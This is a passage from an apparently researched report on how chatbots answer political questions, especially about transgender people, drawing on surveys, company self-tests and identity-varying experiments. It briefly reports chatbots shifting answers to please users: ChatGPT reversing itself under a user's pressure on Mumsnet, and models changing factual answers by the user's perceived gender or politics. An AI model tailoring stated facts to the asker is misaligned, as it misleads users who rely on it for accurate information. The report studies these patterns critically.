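| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, conservative arguments only | 0.74 | 0.48 |
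| GPT-5.4, liberal arguments only | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, both sides | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Liberals approved of four of the five models' default answers more than conservatives did. The gap in approval was 0.12 for GPT-5.4 and 0.06 for Claude, compared with 0.28 for openly liberal arguments. Conservatives still scored all five models' default answers far higher than openly liberal ones.

The answers with both sides' arguments reached maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues. On average, each side's approval of them was only about 0.06 lower than its approval of answers with its own arguments alone. Some readers disliked hearing the other side. Conservatives' approval fell by about 26 points on abortion, and one participant objected that there were "not two sides" to school vouchers.

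### Approval of answers about trans athletes

Trans athletes were one of the 20 issues. Participants had to support or oppose the requirement Pew had asked about. They could not choose neither, as Pew's respondents could, so each side probably includes some people without a firm view.

Every issue, including trans athletes, had at least one answer with an approval score above 0.60 from both sides, so people who disagree about trans athletes can approve of the same answer. But approval was lower on this issue than on most. In a statistical model that controlled for the type of answer and the reader's characteristics, approval was lower for trans athletes and healthcare and higher for hate speech and labour unions.

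Grok's default answers on trans athletes leaned conservative, which fits the Washington Post's test, where its answer on trans rights gave only the right-leaning side. The two tests used different versions of Grok, different questions and different judges, so their agreement is better evidence of a conservative lean than either result alone. It doesn't prove that xAI singled out the subject, because Grok's answers on deportation and on taxing the wealthy also leaned conservative. Its answers on abortion, affirmative action and a universal basic income leaned liberal, so its overall average was almost perfectly balanced.

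Averages could also be misleading for the other four models, GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. Their answers got more approval from liberals than from conservatives overall, but on school vouchers and hate speech the reverse was true of most models' default answers. Given the overall lean, opponents of the sport requirement probably preferred the four models' answers on trans athletes. Anyone can check this by calculating the scores for the issue from the individual ratings, which Stray and colleagues have released in a dataset called PARETO.

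A difference of 0.06 on a single issue could easily be due to chance. About 1,490 people rated an answer on each issue, but only about 186 rated each model's default answers, and these 186 were divided between the two sides. The participants were volunteers from the online panel Prolific, younger than the general population and mostly women. Approval is calculated for each side separately, so it matters little that one side was larger than the other. But because of the sample's age and sex makeup, its supporters of the sport requirement may hold milder views than supporters in the general population.

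The questions may have affected the ratings. Participants approved less of answers to charged questions than of answers to neutral ones. One question on trans athletes was the taunt about missing gold medals. A model might agree with it, correct its premise or turn to the general debate. The ten questions leaned equally often to each side, so a model that simply agreed with the user might not have appeared biased on average.

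### Companies' tests of their own models

OpenAI and Anthropic also measure political bias in their models. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a set of about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five questions per topic written from different political perspectives. The questions about motherhood include the plain "Are young moms happy?" and one about why so many young women are "brainwashed" into seeing children as a curse. OpenAI wrote reference answers that follow its published standard of objectivity and used them to develop a scoring scheme, which an automated grader applies.

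Anthropic's test gives a model pairs of prompts and measures whether it treats both equally well, whether it acknowledges opposing perspectives and how often it refuses. Harvey (2025), in *Anthropic*, reports that the company applied the test to six models, including Claude, GPT-5, Gemini, Grok and Llama, and released the data. Anthropic has since included these measures in documentation for new models, such as the Claude Opus 4.5 system card.

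A test with paired prompts could detect the pattern seen in 2024 on women's tournaments. If one prompt asked for the case for teams based on sex at birth and the other for the case against, a model that refused only the first would score badly. But a model might score well by writing two equally good essays and still favour one side when a user asks a neutral question.

Neither company's overall score measures bias on gender identity specifically. OpenAI names gender roles and parenting as examples of its cultural topics, but a model could answer questions about young mothers even-handedly and still be one-sided on puberty blockers. Each topic has five of OpenAI's 500 questions, or 1%, so even a severe bias on one would barely change the overall score.

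Hall considers these tests serious and useful but objects to the companies using their own models to judge bias. A model that acquired a political lean in training may fail to detect the same lean in an answer. He and his colleagues also found that models' ratings of bias often differed from those of American readers. He argues that the public would have little reason to trust companies that grade themselves, even if the ratings were accurate.

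Anthropic partly addressed the first concern by using GPT-5 as a second grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* includes some pairs on which the graders disagreed, with Claude judging that the answers lacked even-handedness. Anthropic suggests that Claude gave more weight to whether the two answers were comparable in substance and quality. This is evidence that Claude wasn't always the more lenient grader. But GPT's own default answers lean left in all three independent audits, so the two graders could share a bias that their agreement wouldn't reveal. In PoliticsBench, three language models gave a slightly liberal score even to an answer written to be balanced.

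Stray and colleagues also criticise the companies' tests as proprietary, opaque about their methods, and limited to the American divide between liberals and conservatives. The charge of secrecy applies less to Anthropic, which published its prompts and code for others to use. Automated judges also have a practical advantage, because a company can repeat an automated test for every new version of a model, whereas Hall acknowledges that large surveys are too expensive to run regularly. A reasonable compromise would be to survey a small group of users and check the automated judge against their ratings, at least if the group included enough people with restrictive views on gender identity.

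### Perceived slant and majority opinion

An answer can agree with most of the public and still seem slanted. Suppose a chatbot argues only for teams based on sex at birth. It agrees with 66% of Americans, according to Pew, but many readers would call it slanted to the right because it leaves out the case for inclusion. A chatbot that presents both sides would probably seem more neutral, although it doesn't endorse the majority's position. If a both-sides answer counts as choosing "neither", OpinionQA's similarity measure would score the one-sided answer higher.

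The Washington Post's scheme counted an answer as left-leaning if it argued only against conquering foreign territory, although most Americans, including most Republicans, probably agree with that position. On the death penalty, the scheme and a comparison with public opinion give the same result. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek argued only against it, and The Decoder points out that a majority of Americans have supported it for decades.

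Maximum equal approval ignores the size of the two sides, so it gives the 15% of Americans who oppose the sport requirement as much weight as the 66% who favour it. Stray and colleagues defend this as a protection for minorities, though they accept that some people may prefer approval in proportion to each side's size. Under either rule, a high score means that people on both sides accept an answer, even if it doesn't resemble what most of them think.

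Hall told Harrison that what users perceive as neutral may not be factually correct, and that correct statements may not seem neutral. This is especially difficult for medical treatment of minors, where people disagree about the strength of the evidence as well as about values. A careful account of the limits of the evidence for puberty blockers could seem slanted both to a reader who thinks that evidence is settled and to one who thinks there is no good evidence at all.

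Whether readers see an answer as slanted also depends on what they are used to hearing, and the readers in these audits were American. Americans lean against a third gender option on official documents, while Thais strongly support one, so an answer that gives both sides equal space might seem fair to most Americans but hostile to many Thais. Stray and colleagues hope to see their method applied in other countries, where raters could judge answers against their own public debate.

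## Close readings of what chatbots say about trans people

Academic researchers and a British news publisher have each audited chatbots by whether trans people find the answers accurate and respectful. Approval ratings and counts of arguments don't measure this, only how an answer strikes the two sides of a debate. Both auditors found the chatbots more supportive of trans people than expected, but still judged the answers inadequate. Conservative and gender-critical writers, who generally want law and policy to follow sex rather than gender identity, have criticised the same chatbots for the opposite reason, though with much less evidence.

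### Quora questions read from a trans standpoint

*Transphobia is in the Eye of the Prompter* (Scheuerman, Weathington and colleagues, 2025) describes a late 2023 test in which ChatGPT and Meta's Llama answered the 825 questions that DeVito and her co-authors had taken from Quora. Most of the questions expressed anti-trans sentiment, according to Northeastern University, although DeVito thinks people mostly asked them in good faith.

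Scheuerman and colleagues read the answers using reflexive analysis, in which researchers draw on their own experience to interpret a text and examine how that experience affects their reading. When two researchers disagree, they try to explain the disagreement rather than remove it as an error. In a conventional content analysis, by contrast, several people sort texts into fixed categories and report how often they agreed. The team gave priority to knowledge of the trans community and had both trans and cisgender (not trans) members.

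Most answers were supportive, even to highly hostile questions, but about 12% were openly transphobic. In one, the model claimed to be a 60-year-old Black woman and gave a hostile opinion that had little to do with the question. The models did well on simple matters of courtesy and worst on medical ones. When asked about gender-affirming care, a model might describe the research and success rates, then add that the user had a right to disagree. DeVito objects to that remark because she thinks it excuses harm. A reader who considers the policy open to debate would probably see the remark as ordinary politeness.

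More often the hostility was subtle, or the information was out of date. DeVito compares the models to allies who want to help "but haven't done the reading". A sympathetic answer could fail in this way by using the phrase "born in the wrong body". Many trans people now dislike the phrase because it doesn't match how they feel about their bodies, though it was long a common way to explain their lives and much of the public would still take it as kind.

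The audit is fairly strong evidence that these two models gave mostly supportive answers, since hostile questions and readers alert to hostility should both have made the answers look worse. It also suggests that the models weren't simply agreeing with whoever asked. But a supportive answer is not necessarily a progressive position on policy. A chatbot that responds to an insult by calling for equal treatment expresses a view shared by the 71% of Americans who told PRRI that trans people deserve the same rights and protections as others. The audit therefore can't show how far the models were from public opinion. Both models are also almost three years old now.

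### QueerAF's 504 answers

QueerAF, a British non-profit LGBTQIA+ publisher, ran a similar investigation on newer models. Its founder, Jamie Wareham, invited newsletter readers to help shape it, in a message describing media rhetoric as full of anti-trans hate. More than 180 readers sent in questions and concerns. Chloe Turner, who researches transgender disinformation at Goldsmiths in London, then put 168 questions to each of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Parsons (2026) reports in *Revealed* that the questions covered trans history, safety, policy, healthcare, personal experience and politics.

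The models in QueerAF's investigation did not give largely transphobic information, although its *Understand the LGBTQIA+ news* (2026) acknowledges that the publisher had strongly suspected they would. QueerAF's *In the ‘room of one’ that AI chats create* (2026) reports that the investigation rated four in five answers fully accurate and found nothing acutely harmful in two-thirds. Answers to questions such as whether trans people are a danger to society were "better than feared". This finding deserves some weight because an auditor has little reason to invent a result that contradicts its own suspicion.

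The two ratings also show that QueerAF judged some fully accurate answers to be partly harmful. If a third of the answers contained something acutely harmful and only a fifth fell short of full accuracy, at least 13% of all the answers must have been fully accurate but still contained something acutely harmful. Turner describes the problem as answers that cite real reports and rulings but still give a distorted picture.

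In one example, Maureen, an invented mother in England, has a child who has just come out as trans. The school says the child must use either the toilets that match the sex recorded at birth or a separate, individual one, and Maureen asks whether that is normal. Gemini said it was completely normal and advised her to make sure the alternative toilet was practical instead of objecting to the rule. QueerAF faults this answer because a parent might accept the rule without learning that anyone contests it. The advice is closer to the restrictive side than to the progressive one, and most British respondents in the 2025 Ipsos survey were also on the restrictive side. This is a single answer about one school's rule, but it shows that a major chatbot's advice is not always more progressive than national opinion.

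### What the 94% figure measures

Of the 504 answers, 94% (about 474) contained at least one legal or medical term, which is the finding in Parsons' headline. The legal references included the Equality Act, the Gender Recognition Act and court rulings. The medical ones included the National Health Service and clinical or diagnostic language. Parsons also gives "biological", "psychological" and "developmental" as examples of medical framing. Turner concludes that the models present trans life as something for doctors and courts to decide, with little regard for what trans people know about themselves.

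One term is a low bar for that conclusion. Suppose every answer has 20 sentences, and each sentence has a 13% chance of containing one of the terms, independently of the rest. The share of answers with at least one term is then

1 − 0.87²⁰ ≈ 0.94

On average, fewer than three of the 20 sentences would contain a term. A long answer about trans writers that mentioned the Gender Recognition Act once would count the same as one written entirely in clinical language. The number of terms per hundred words, or the share of answers that open with law or medicine, would be more informative.

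Some of the questions also made such terms hard to avoid. One asked why some people are transgender, which is difficult to answer without mentioning biology or psychology. Still, the questions on policy and healthcare can't account for the whole result. Even if they had made up half the questions and every answer to them had contained a term, 88% of the remaining answers must have contained one too. Parsons reports that the framing appeared even when the question was about something else. QueerAF gives the example that a question about the meaning of "non-binary" could lead to a paragraph on the legal definition of biological sex. Separate figures for the questions on history and personal experience would make the case much more convincing than the total does.

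The figure also needs a comparison group. An auditor could ask the same models why some people are gay or left-handed, or whether immigrants are a danger to society, and count the legal and medical terms in the same way. If the rate were 90% for those questions too, it would mean the models answer questions about groups of people formally in general. Trans-led charities could also answer the 168 questions themselves. Their answers would probably mention the Equality Act often, because people who need help with an employer or a school need to know the law. Finally, measuring the rate in British news articles would test Parsons' explanation that the models repeat common narratives in the British media.

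About a fifth of the answers with legal or medical terms, roughly 95, drew on the Cass Review, an independent review of gender services for children in England. The review, published in 2024, judged the evidence for puberty-suppressing drugs to be weak. Only a handful of the answers that drew on it mentioned that it is disputed. QueerAF calls the review widely discredited, but the NHS accepted its recommendations. An answer that cites the review should probably mention both the dispute and the NHS's acceptance. QueerAF faults answers that leave out the dispute, while an auditor who regards the review as settled science would fault answers that mention it.

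### Conservative and gender-critical tests

No conservative or gender-critical organisation is known to have published an audit of chatbot answers about trans people with a stated method and full results. These organisations have mostly published criticism of individual answers.

In an early example, described in Zeisloft's *What Is A Woman?*, the conservative outlet The Daily Wire asked ChatGPT questions similar to those in Matt Walsh's documentary of the same name. Zeisloft concluded that Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, leaned noticeably left, especially on LGBTQ matters. In a separate article, The Daily Wire acknowledged that ChatGPT had attempted some nuance on trans women in women's sport. A writer for Mind Matters more systematically asked various chatbots the same question about sex and gender over about a year. In *AI Chatbot Claude Passed My “Sex and Gender” Test. I’m Impressed* (2023),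 the writer reported that Claude was the first to pass. Repeating a question makes it possible to compare chatbots, but passing depended on one writer's opinion, and one question can't represent the whole subject.

MRC Free Speech America (2025), part of the conservative Media Research Center, objected that Gemini accepted people's right to determine their own gender but treated Israel's choice of Jerusalem as its capital as open to dispute. Comparing answers is a sensible way to look for a double standard, though these two cases differ in much besides their politics. The same organisation has been more careful on other subjects. NewsBusters' *Woke AI Fights Back, Attacks Trump* gives the dates of a July 2025 test in which its researchers put the same prompts about political leaders to seven chatbots.

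In *Helpful or Harmful?*, a piece for the gender-critical group Genspect, Allison reports that ChatGPT's answers favour the belief that everyone has an innate gender identity. Allison's main source is Peter James Steven, who built a chatbot that draws on posts by detransitioners, people who have stopped or reversed a gender transition. Steven chose a Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, because he found that answers from Western models upheld beliefs about gender identity and answers from the Chinese ones he tried did not. This difference would be important if it held up, but the evidence is one developer's experience of choosing a model. In the Washington Post's test, another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, leaned clearly left on politics in general.

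Steven and Parsons also disagree about models' training text. Steven thinks the internet is overwhelmingly positive about trans people, while Parsons blames hostile or narrow coverage in the British press. Both could be partly right, since models learn from both kinds of text, and neither has measured how much of each they learn from.

Media sympathetic to trans people have published equally weak tests. PinkNews' *We asked seven AI tools to list 'pros and cons' of transphobia* (2025) describes the replies to a single prompt. A DeepSeek chatbot posing as Margaret Thatcher listed protecting women's spaces among the pros. Asking for the advantages of transphobia tests whether a chatbot will follow a loaded instruction, but it doesn't show how the chatbot would answer an ordinary question.

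The test by Issues & Insights (2026) might be a better model for a conservative audit. It asked each of four chatbots 100 questions, some written to draw out falsehoods common on the left and others to draw out falsehoods common on the right. Checking for errors in both directions can reveal a lean opposite to the one the auditor expected. Of the 400 answers, 74 were false, and every chatbot except Grok repeated more of the left's falsehoods than the right's. These results combine all subjects, so they don't isolate answers about trans people.

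### The Supreme Court ruling as a possible test

The ruling in For Women Scotland would suit an audit of this kind, because an auditor can check a chatbot's account of it against a public text. The case concerned the meaning of "man", "woman" and "sex" in the Equality Act 2010, according to the UK Supreme Court's press summary, *For Women Scotland Ltd (Appellant) v The Scottish Ministers (Respondent)* (2025). Halls explains in *UK Supreme Court holds “sex” in the Equality Act 2010* that the court held that "woman" in the Act means a biological woman and does not include a trans woman with a Gender Recognition Certificate. The court stressed that it was not its role to define the word outside the Act, according to DLA Piper's *For Women Scotland Ltd v The Scottish Ministers (2025)*.

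A chatbot could get this wrong in either direction. It might overstate the victory of the group that brought the case by claiming that the court had defined "woman" for every purpose. Or it might claim that trans people had lost all legal protection from discrimination, although the Act still protects them under the heading of gender reassignment. Counting both kinds of error would show whether a chatbot makes one more often than the other.

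The closest thing to such a test is an anecdote from the British forum Mumsnet. In the thread *I asked ChatGPT what rights have transwomen lost*, WallaceinAnderland (2025) recounts that ChatGPT first mentioned access to single-sex spaces and sports. After further discussion, it agreed that trans women had lost no rights, because they had never been entitled to that access. The user presented this as an admission, but ChatGPT may have changed its answer only because the user pressed it. Both answers are also partly true, since the court was interpreting what the Act had always meant, but many organisations had previously read it differently and let trans women in.

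### One answer judged by several standards

When asked why some people are transgender, ChatGPT named a combination of biological, developmental and social factors, and added that being transgender is generally not a choice or a result of poor parenting. This answer seems progressive compared with American public opinion, since Americans are more likely to attribute being transgender to upbringing and environment than to biology, according to Gallup. But QueerAF regards being trans as one form of human diversity that science can't neatly explain, and so faults the answer for its clinical language.

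Conservatives and trans advocates have also reacted differently to similar answers about crime. The American Spectator, a conservative magazine, criticised Copilot and ChatGPT for playing down violence by trans prisoners after they answered that trans people do not have higher crime rates than the general population. QueerAF was pleasantly surprised by the answers it got when it asked how many sex offenders are transgender. Neither reaction shows whether the chatbots' statistics were correct.

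How Claude's answer about public toilets is judged depends heavily on the standard used. When asked how much risk trans women pose to cisgender women there, Claude described the physical risk as statistically negligible. It then called access to toilets a highly contested question and set out the views of two gender-critical groups, Sex Matters and For Women Scotland, and two groups that support trans rights, Stonewall and TransActual.

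| Standard | Likely verdict on Claude's answer |
|---|---|
| QueerAF's trans-centred reading | Inadequate, because it repeats the arguments of groups whose claims about danger its own statistics contradict |
| Which side's arguments it contains, as in the Washington Post's test | Both sides |
| British opinion on access, as measured by Ipsos | Takes no position, while 54% opposed access and 30% supported it |
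| A gender-critical reading | Possibly too progressive, because it puts the low risk first |

QueerAF's objection is strongest if the opponents' case rests only on assault. However, some people oppose access for privacy reasons, which crime figures can't refute. An advocacy group may consider even the word "contested" a fault. *GLAAD warnt*, an article on the German news site queer.de, reports that the president of GLAAD, an American LGBTQ organisation, rejects neutrality and objects to AI systems that treat LGBTQ equality as "controversial". The Decoder reports that Gemini was the most balanced of the six models in the Washington Post's test because it nearly always presented both sides. QueerAF's *AI was set up to fail LGBTQIA+ people* (2026) criticises this approach as a "neutral middle".

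These verdicts may be compatible. A chatbot that is more supportive of trans people than most of the public, but less supportive than most trans people would like, will seem progressive compared with a national poll and inadequate to a trans reader. That reader's complaint is therefore not evidence that the chatbot is conservative, nor does a gap with the polls show that it serves trans users well.

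Trans people also don't all judge chatbot answers by the same standard. The trans members of Scheuerman's team sometimes disagreed with each other, and so did participants in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), a study of how people of different genders judged ChatGPT. Some trans and non-binary participants liked the neutrality of answers about an unspecified "person", while others thought those answers overlooked non-binary people. When ChatGPT wrote about non-binary people, trans and non-binary participants reacted with frustration and sometimes outrage, and called the answers condescending and stereotypical. The men and women in the study also noticed that these answers dwelt too much on struggles with identity. On that point, the groups seem to have differed more in how strongly they objected than in what they noticed.

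## Experiments that change the user's country, religion, language or identity

Majority opinion about official documents differs between Thailand and Great Britain, so a chatbot could match both only by adapting its answers to the user. An audit that includes no information about the user would miss this adaptation, so several experiments have varied the user's stated country or religion, the language of the prompt, or signs of identity in earlier messages. Most used questions about gay people, LGBTQ+ people as a group or politics in general, so they are only indirect evidence about transgender questions.

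A chatbot can adapt its tone, its stance or both. Suppose a user writes that she is a conservative Muslim and asks whether adults should be able to change the sex on their documents by declaration. If the chatbot acknowledges her faith and then gives its usual answer, it has changed only its tone, whereas switching from yes to no changes its stance. If it stops taking a position and sets out both sides, its stance changes less but still moves closer to the views of a restrictive public.

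### Hostile statements with a stated country or religion

Vicsek, Vancsó and colleagues (2024) tested how ChatGPT 3.5 and Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, responded to hostile opinions about gay people in *Exploring LGBTQ+ Bias in Generative AI Answers*. Of the eight statements they wrote, five called being gay abnormal, wrong, immoral, sinful or unjustifiable, and three opposed equal rights, marriage or adoption for gay people. Each statement appeared once on its own and once after each of four openings: "I live in Russia", "I live in Saudi Arabia", "I am an Orthodox Christian" and "I am a Conservative Muslim". On 3 February 2024, the team sent all 40 prompts to each chatbot ten times, in English and in separate chats, and collected 800 answers. No prompt mentioned transgender people, but the answers often discussed LGBTQ+ people in general.

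Two of the researchers and a doctoral student sorted the text into categories and calculated each category's share of the words. Explicit support meant that the chatbot expressed a supportive view in its own voice, such as that homosexuality is a natural variation. Implicit support meant that it attributed such a view to others, such as a psychological association. Other categories covered vague appeals to openness, calls to respect diverse opinions, and explicit support for the hostile view. Because the percentages are shares of words, they don't show how many answers took a given position.

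When the user stated no background, explicit support for the hostile view made up 0.56% of ChatGPT's words and 1.60% of Bard's. Across 80 answers from each chatbot, that averages about one word per answer for ChatGPT and two for Bard. These figures include even phrases such as "your beliefs are valid", which Bard often followed with disagreement in the same sentence.

The chatbots differed much more in how they opposed the hostile view. Explicit support for LGBTQ+ people made up 54% of Bard's text and 14% of ChatGPT's. Calls for respect for diverse opinions made up another 14% of ChatGPT's text and 1% of Bard's. In ChatGPT's case these calls were probably a stock phrase, since it also used them when the team sent it statements in favour of LGBTQ+ rights.

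Vicsek and colleagues also looked for two kinds of argument. They classed text as culturally relativist if it attributed differences of opinion to culture or religion, usually with a call to respect those differences. They classed explicit support as rights-based if it appealed to human rights, dignity or the harm of discrimination. The table gives shares of each chatbot's words.

| Stated background | ChatGPT: explicit support, % | ChatGPT: cultural relativism, % | Bard: explicit support, % | Bard: rights-based support, % |
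|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 | 13.5 | 53.7 | 19.9 |
| Lives in Russia | 11.0 | 17.1 | 53.8 | 23.5 |
| Lives in Saudi Arabia | 9.3 | 17.9 | 52.9 | 23.7 |
| Orthodox Christian | 7.8 | 10.8 | 27.8 | 5.5 |
| Conservative Muslim | 7.5 | 24.0 | 28.4 | 4.6 |

A stated religion reduced explicit support for LGBTQ+ people more than a stated country did. Bard's percentages are misleading, however, because its answers became longer when the user gave a background. Its average answer contained about 71 words of explicit support when the user gave no background. That fell to 47 for a conservative Muslim and 62 for an Orthodox Christian, but rose to 98 for a user in Saudi Arabia and 121 for a user in Russia. ChatGPT's answers stayed about the same length, and its explicit support fell from 24 words to between 13 and 18, roughly one short sentence less.

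Neither chatbot adopted the user's view. With a stated background, explicit support for the hostile view averaged 0.56% of ChatGPT's text, the same as without one, and 0.27% of Bard's. Most of the change was in tone and emphasis. But the share of ChatGPT's text saying that opinions differ also rose from 11% to 17%, and some of its answers may have stopped taking a side, though shares of words can't show how many.

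Vicsek and colleagues suggest that religion had more effect because people usually discuss religions in terms of values, whereas a country's laws are open to criticism on human-rights grounds. A simpler possibility is that "I am a Conservative Muslim" expresses a conviction, while "I live in Russia" gives a location, and a polite chatbot may respond more gently to a conviction. The experiment also had no liberal or neutral background for comparison, such as living in Sweden. ChatGPT's explicit support fell with all four backgrounds, so it may have been adapting to conservative users or using part of each answer to address whatever personal detail they gave.

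Both models are now obsolete, and their successors may adapt more. Vicsek and colleagues cite a January 2024 interview in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he expected future versions of ChatGPT to reflect the values of users and countries more closely. He ruled out letting the model endorse killing gay people but accepted that it might express other views about them that he did not share. Törnberg and Schimmel found a rightward shift when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican. That shift is a clearer change of stance than any in the 2024 experiment, but it concerned American politics in general.

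### Statements on LGBTQI rights in five languages

*CIVICS* (Pistilli, Leidinger and colleagues, 2024) varied the language instead of the user's background. It used 699 statements in English, French, German, Italian and Turkish from sources such as governments, news agencies and civil rights groups, and 194 of them concerned LGBTQI rights. Some of these probably concern transgender people directly, since one label was "gender inclusivity" and one German source was a Justice Ministry page on self-determination, the German term for changing one's recorded gender by declaration. However, the paper reports agreement for LGBTQI rights as a single subject.

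The first test used seven base models, five of them from Chinese developers. For each statement, Pistilli and colleagues wrote three prompts that asked whether it was right and three that asked whether it was wrong, then compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". They rated a model as agreeing or disagreeing if most of the prompts favored that answer, and as neutral otherwise. Neutral was the most common rating overall. Every model agreed with the English statements on LGBTQI rights more often than it disagreed.

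Results in Italian and Turkish were more mixed, and the developer's country did not predict them. Yi 34B and DeepSeek's model are both Chinese, but Yi 34B mostly disagreed with the Turkish statements and DeepSeek's model mostly agreed with them. Meta's Llama 3 70B disagreed more often than it agreed in both languages.

These differences are weak evidence that the models' stance depends on language. The Turkish statements came from Turkish sources and were not translations of the English ones, so the models were judging different claims. Several results also reversed when Pistilli and colleagues reworded the question to ask about the "values expressed" in each statement. Llama 3 70B went from leaning towards disagreement to leaning towards agreement in Italian, and DeepSeek's model switched from agreement to disagreement in Turkish.

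The second test allows a better comparison because five chat models saw the French, German, Italian and Turkish statements both in the original and in English translation. They judged in free text whether each statement was true. One of the models, Command-R, classified all the answers and labelled 351 of them refusals. At least 240 of these were responses to English translations, so the models refused more often in English even when the claim was the same. This may be because developers did more of their safety training in English. A model's refusal to take a position in one language doesn't show that it held a different position in another.

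LGBTQI rights drew 110 refusals, more than any other subject, and Pistilli and colleagues conclude that models treat this subject and immigration as especially sensitive. But the collection contains many statements on LGBTQI rights, and the subject hardly stands out when refusals are measured against the number of statements. Counting all models and both versions of each statement, there were 57 refusals per 100 statements on LGBTQI rights, 60 on immigration, 50 on disability rights and 45 on social welfare. Alibaba's Qwen produced 257 of the 351 refusals, but the reason it gave most often in English was that it had no access to real-time information, so its refusals may have little to do with reluctance to discuss LGBTQI people.

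When the chat models answered, they usually endorsed statements supporting LGBTQI rights. Their answers differed most on Italian statements, including one in which the advocacy group Arcigay accused Giorgia Meloni's supporters of relentless propaganda against LGBTQI people. Llama rated this true, Command-R rated it false and Google's Gemma declined to answer. A model could reject this accusation and still endorse every right that Arcigay campaigns for.

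The effect of language also varies by model, as Barmettler found with the Swiss referendums. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) reports that models were more willing to endorse limits on human rights in Chinese and Hindi than in English and Spanish. The models' stance changed with the language, but simple changes to the prompt also shifted their answers. The experiment concerned rights in general, so we can only guess whether the same models would accept more restrictions on transgender people in Hindi.

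### Users who appear to be non-binary

Users often give signs of who they are without stating it. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, tested whether such signs affect the answers of Meta's Llama3 and Alibaba's Qwen3. They used 8,011 real conversations between chatbots and 1,396 people who had reported their gender, age, ethnicity and other characteristics. Each prompt contained one of these conversations followed by a new question, as if from the same person. The models had to answer yes or no, and the researchers measured the probability of each answer.

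One set had 132 factual questions on politically charged subjects, such as whether school vouchers improve students' performance or climate change is making extreme weather more common. Kearney and colleagues labelled one answer to each question as liberal and the other as conservative by American standards. Both models were more likely to give the liberal answer after a conversation with a non-binary person than after one with a man. Women and Hispanic users also got more liberal answers, while older users and Black users got more conservative ones.

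The format allowed only yes-or-no answers, so the change was in stance rather than tone. It was apparently small, since the plotted effects are around 0.1 or less in log odds. A shift of 0.1 would raise a 50% chance of the liberal answer to about 52.5%, which would barely affect the gap between a chatbot and the public.

The models may have been reacting to the users' politics more than to their gender. The project that collected the conversations had asked some participants to discuss their values or a controversial subject. Kearney and colleagues adjusted for the type of conversation but not for the opinions people expressed in it. A non-binary user who had just argued for liberal policies would have given the model cues about both politics and gender. Both models were less likely to tell non-binary users than men that they qualified for government benefits, so they did not favour non-binary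 users in general.

The finding concerns who is asking, and none of the example questions Kearney and colleagues give is about gender identity. Non-binary people are only part of the transgender population. A trans woman who reported her gender as female would have counted as a woman in this analysis.

A stated identity can also change what an answer is about. *Unequal Voices* (2025) compared text that models produced when the prompt gave a queer identity, a non-queer identity or none. The models wrote more about pronouns, misgendering and discrimination when the prompt gave a queer identity. In invented conversations between doctors and patients, queer patients were more likely to end up discussing sexual health or medical transition, much as real transgender patients sometimes face questions about transition when they have come about something else. The themes of the models' recommendations,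 however, were largely the same for all groups. These are changes of theme and tone. A text can mention pronouns without taking a position on any policy, so an audit that counted such mentions as progressive would not be measuring the model's positions.

### Chinese, Russian and Arabic-language models

The claim that the major chatbots are more progressive than most publics might hold only for Western models if models from elsewhere took restrictive positions on transgender questions. Several recent tests of Chinese and Russian models are about censorship or institutions, so they provide little direct evidence on this.

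In the CIVICS results, all five Chinese base models agreed more than they disagreed with the English statements on LGBTQI rights. This doesn't fit well with Steven's impression that Chinese models, unlike Western ones, do not uphold beliefs about gender identity. But those models date from 2024 or earlier, and one can support LGBTQI rights without believing that everyone has a gender identity.

Political censorship also varies among Chinese models. In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026), DeepSeek judged conduct in scenarios about institutions more harshly than four Western models did when the text was in Mandarin. The effect was modest, and the paper attributes it to moderation of subjects such as corruption. *R1dacted* (2025) gave QwQ-32B, a model from Alibaba, 10,030 prompts from a study of censorship in DeepSeek's R1. QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13, most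 of them about the Tiananmen Square crackdown. Neither result shows how a Chinese model would answer a question about trans athletes.

A model trained on unfiltered Russian web text might give more restrictive answers when prompted in Russian. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), Russia's 2023 expansion of its restrictions on so-called LGBT propaganda effectively criminalised any public expression that conflicts with the state's position on LGBT rights. Russian-language web text therefore overrepresents the state's view, which is partly why TildeOpen's developers filtered their Russian data. But tuning and text in other languages also affect a model's answers, so the bias in its training data isn't a measure of its stance.

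Russian chatbots might refuse to answer rather than give a restrictive answer. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that YandexGPT and GigaChat, the main Russian models it tested, refused a very high share of questions in Russian, though the questions were about public figures, not LGBTQ subjects. Meduza (2025) says Russians reportedly prefer foreign chatbots to these two, so what ChatGPT or DeepSeek says in Russian may matter to more Russian users than what YandexGPT says.

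Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, whose chatbot runs on an Arabic-focused model called ALLaM. According to The New Arab, the company claims that the model's training data are in "deep alignment" with Islamic and Middle Eastern culture. *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B* rates the model highly on measures including dialect, reasoning and safety. A safety score can't establish the model's position on gender identity, because people disagree about which answers on that subject are safe. The 2024 experiment with users in Saudi Arabia can't establish it either, because it tested American chatbots in English.

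The experiment in *Intersectional Bias in Japanese Large Language Models from a Contextualized Perspective* (2025) does name transgender people. It gave models ambiguous situations, such as one about a rental deposit, and had them choose between a transgender person and someone else or answer "unknown". In the examples on deposits and science doctorates, the larger tuned model answered "unknown", while the smaller and untuned ones often picked a person. The experiment tests for stereotypes, so a model could pass by always answering "unknown", whatever its position on policies about documents, sport or medical care.

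Researchers could fairly easily ask Chinese, Russian and Saudi models policy questions in their users' languages, but comparing the answers with local opinion would be harder because the Ipsos surveys cover none of these countries.

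## Choices by the auditor that change the size of the gap

An auditor who compares a chatbot with public opinion has to decide whose opinion to use, which questions to ask and how to count answers that take no side. Each decision can change the measured gap by tens of percentage points. Several examples in this section use a hypothetical chatbot that gives the progressive answer 90% of the time on every issue, so that only the auditor's choices vary.

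### The benchmark public

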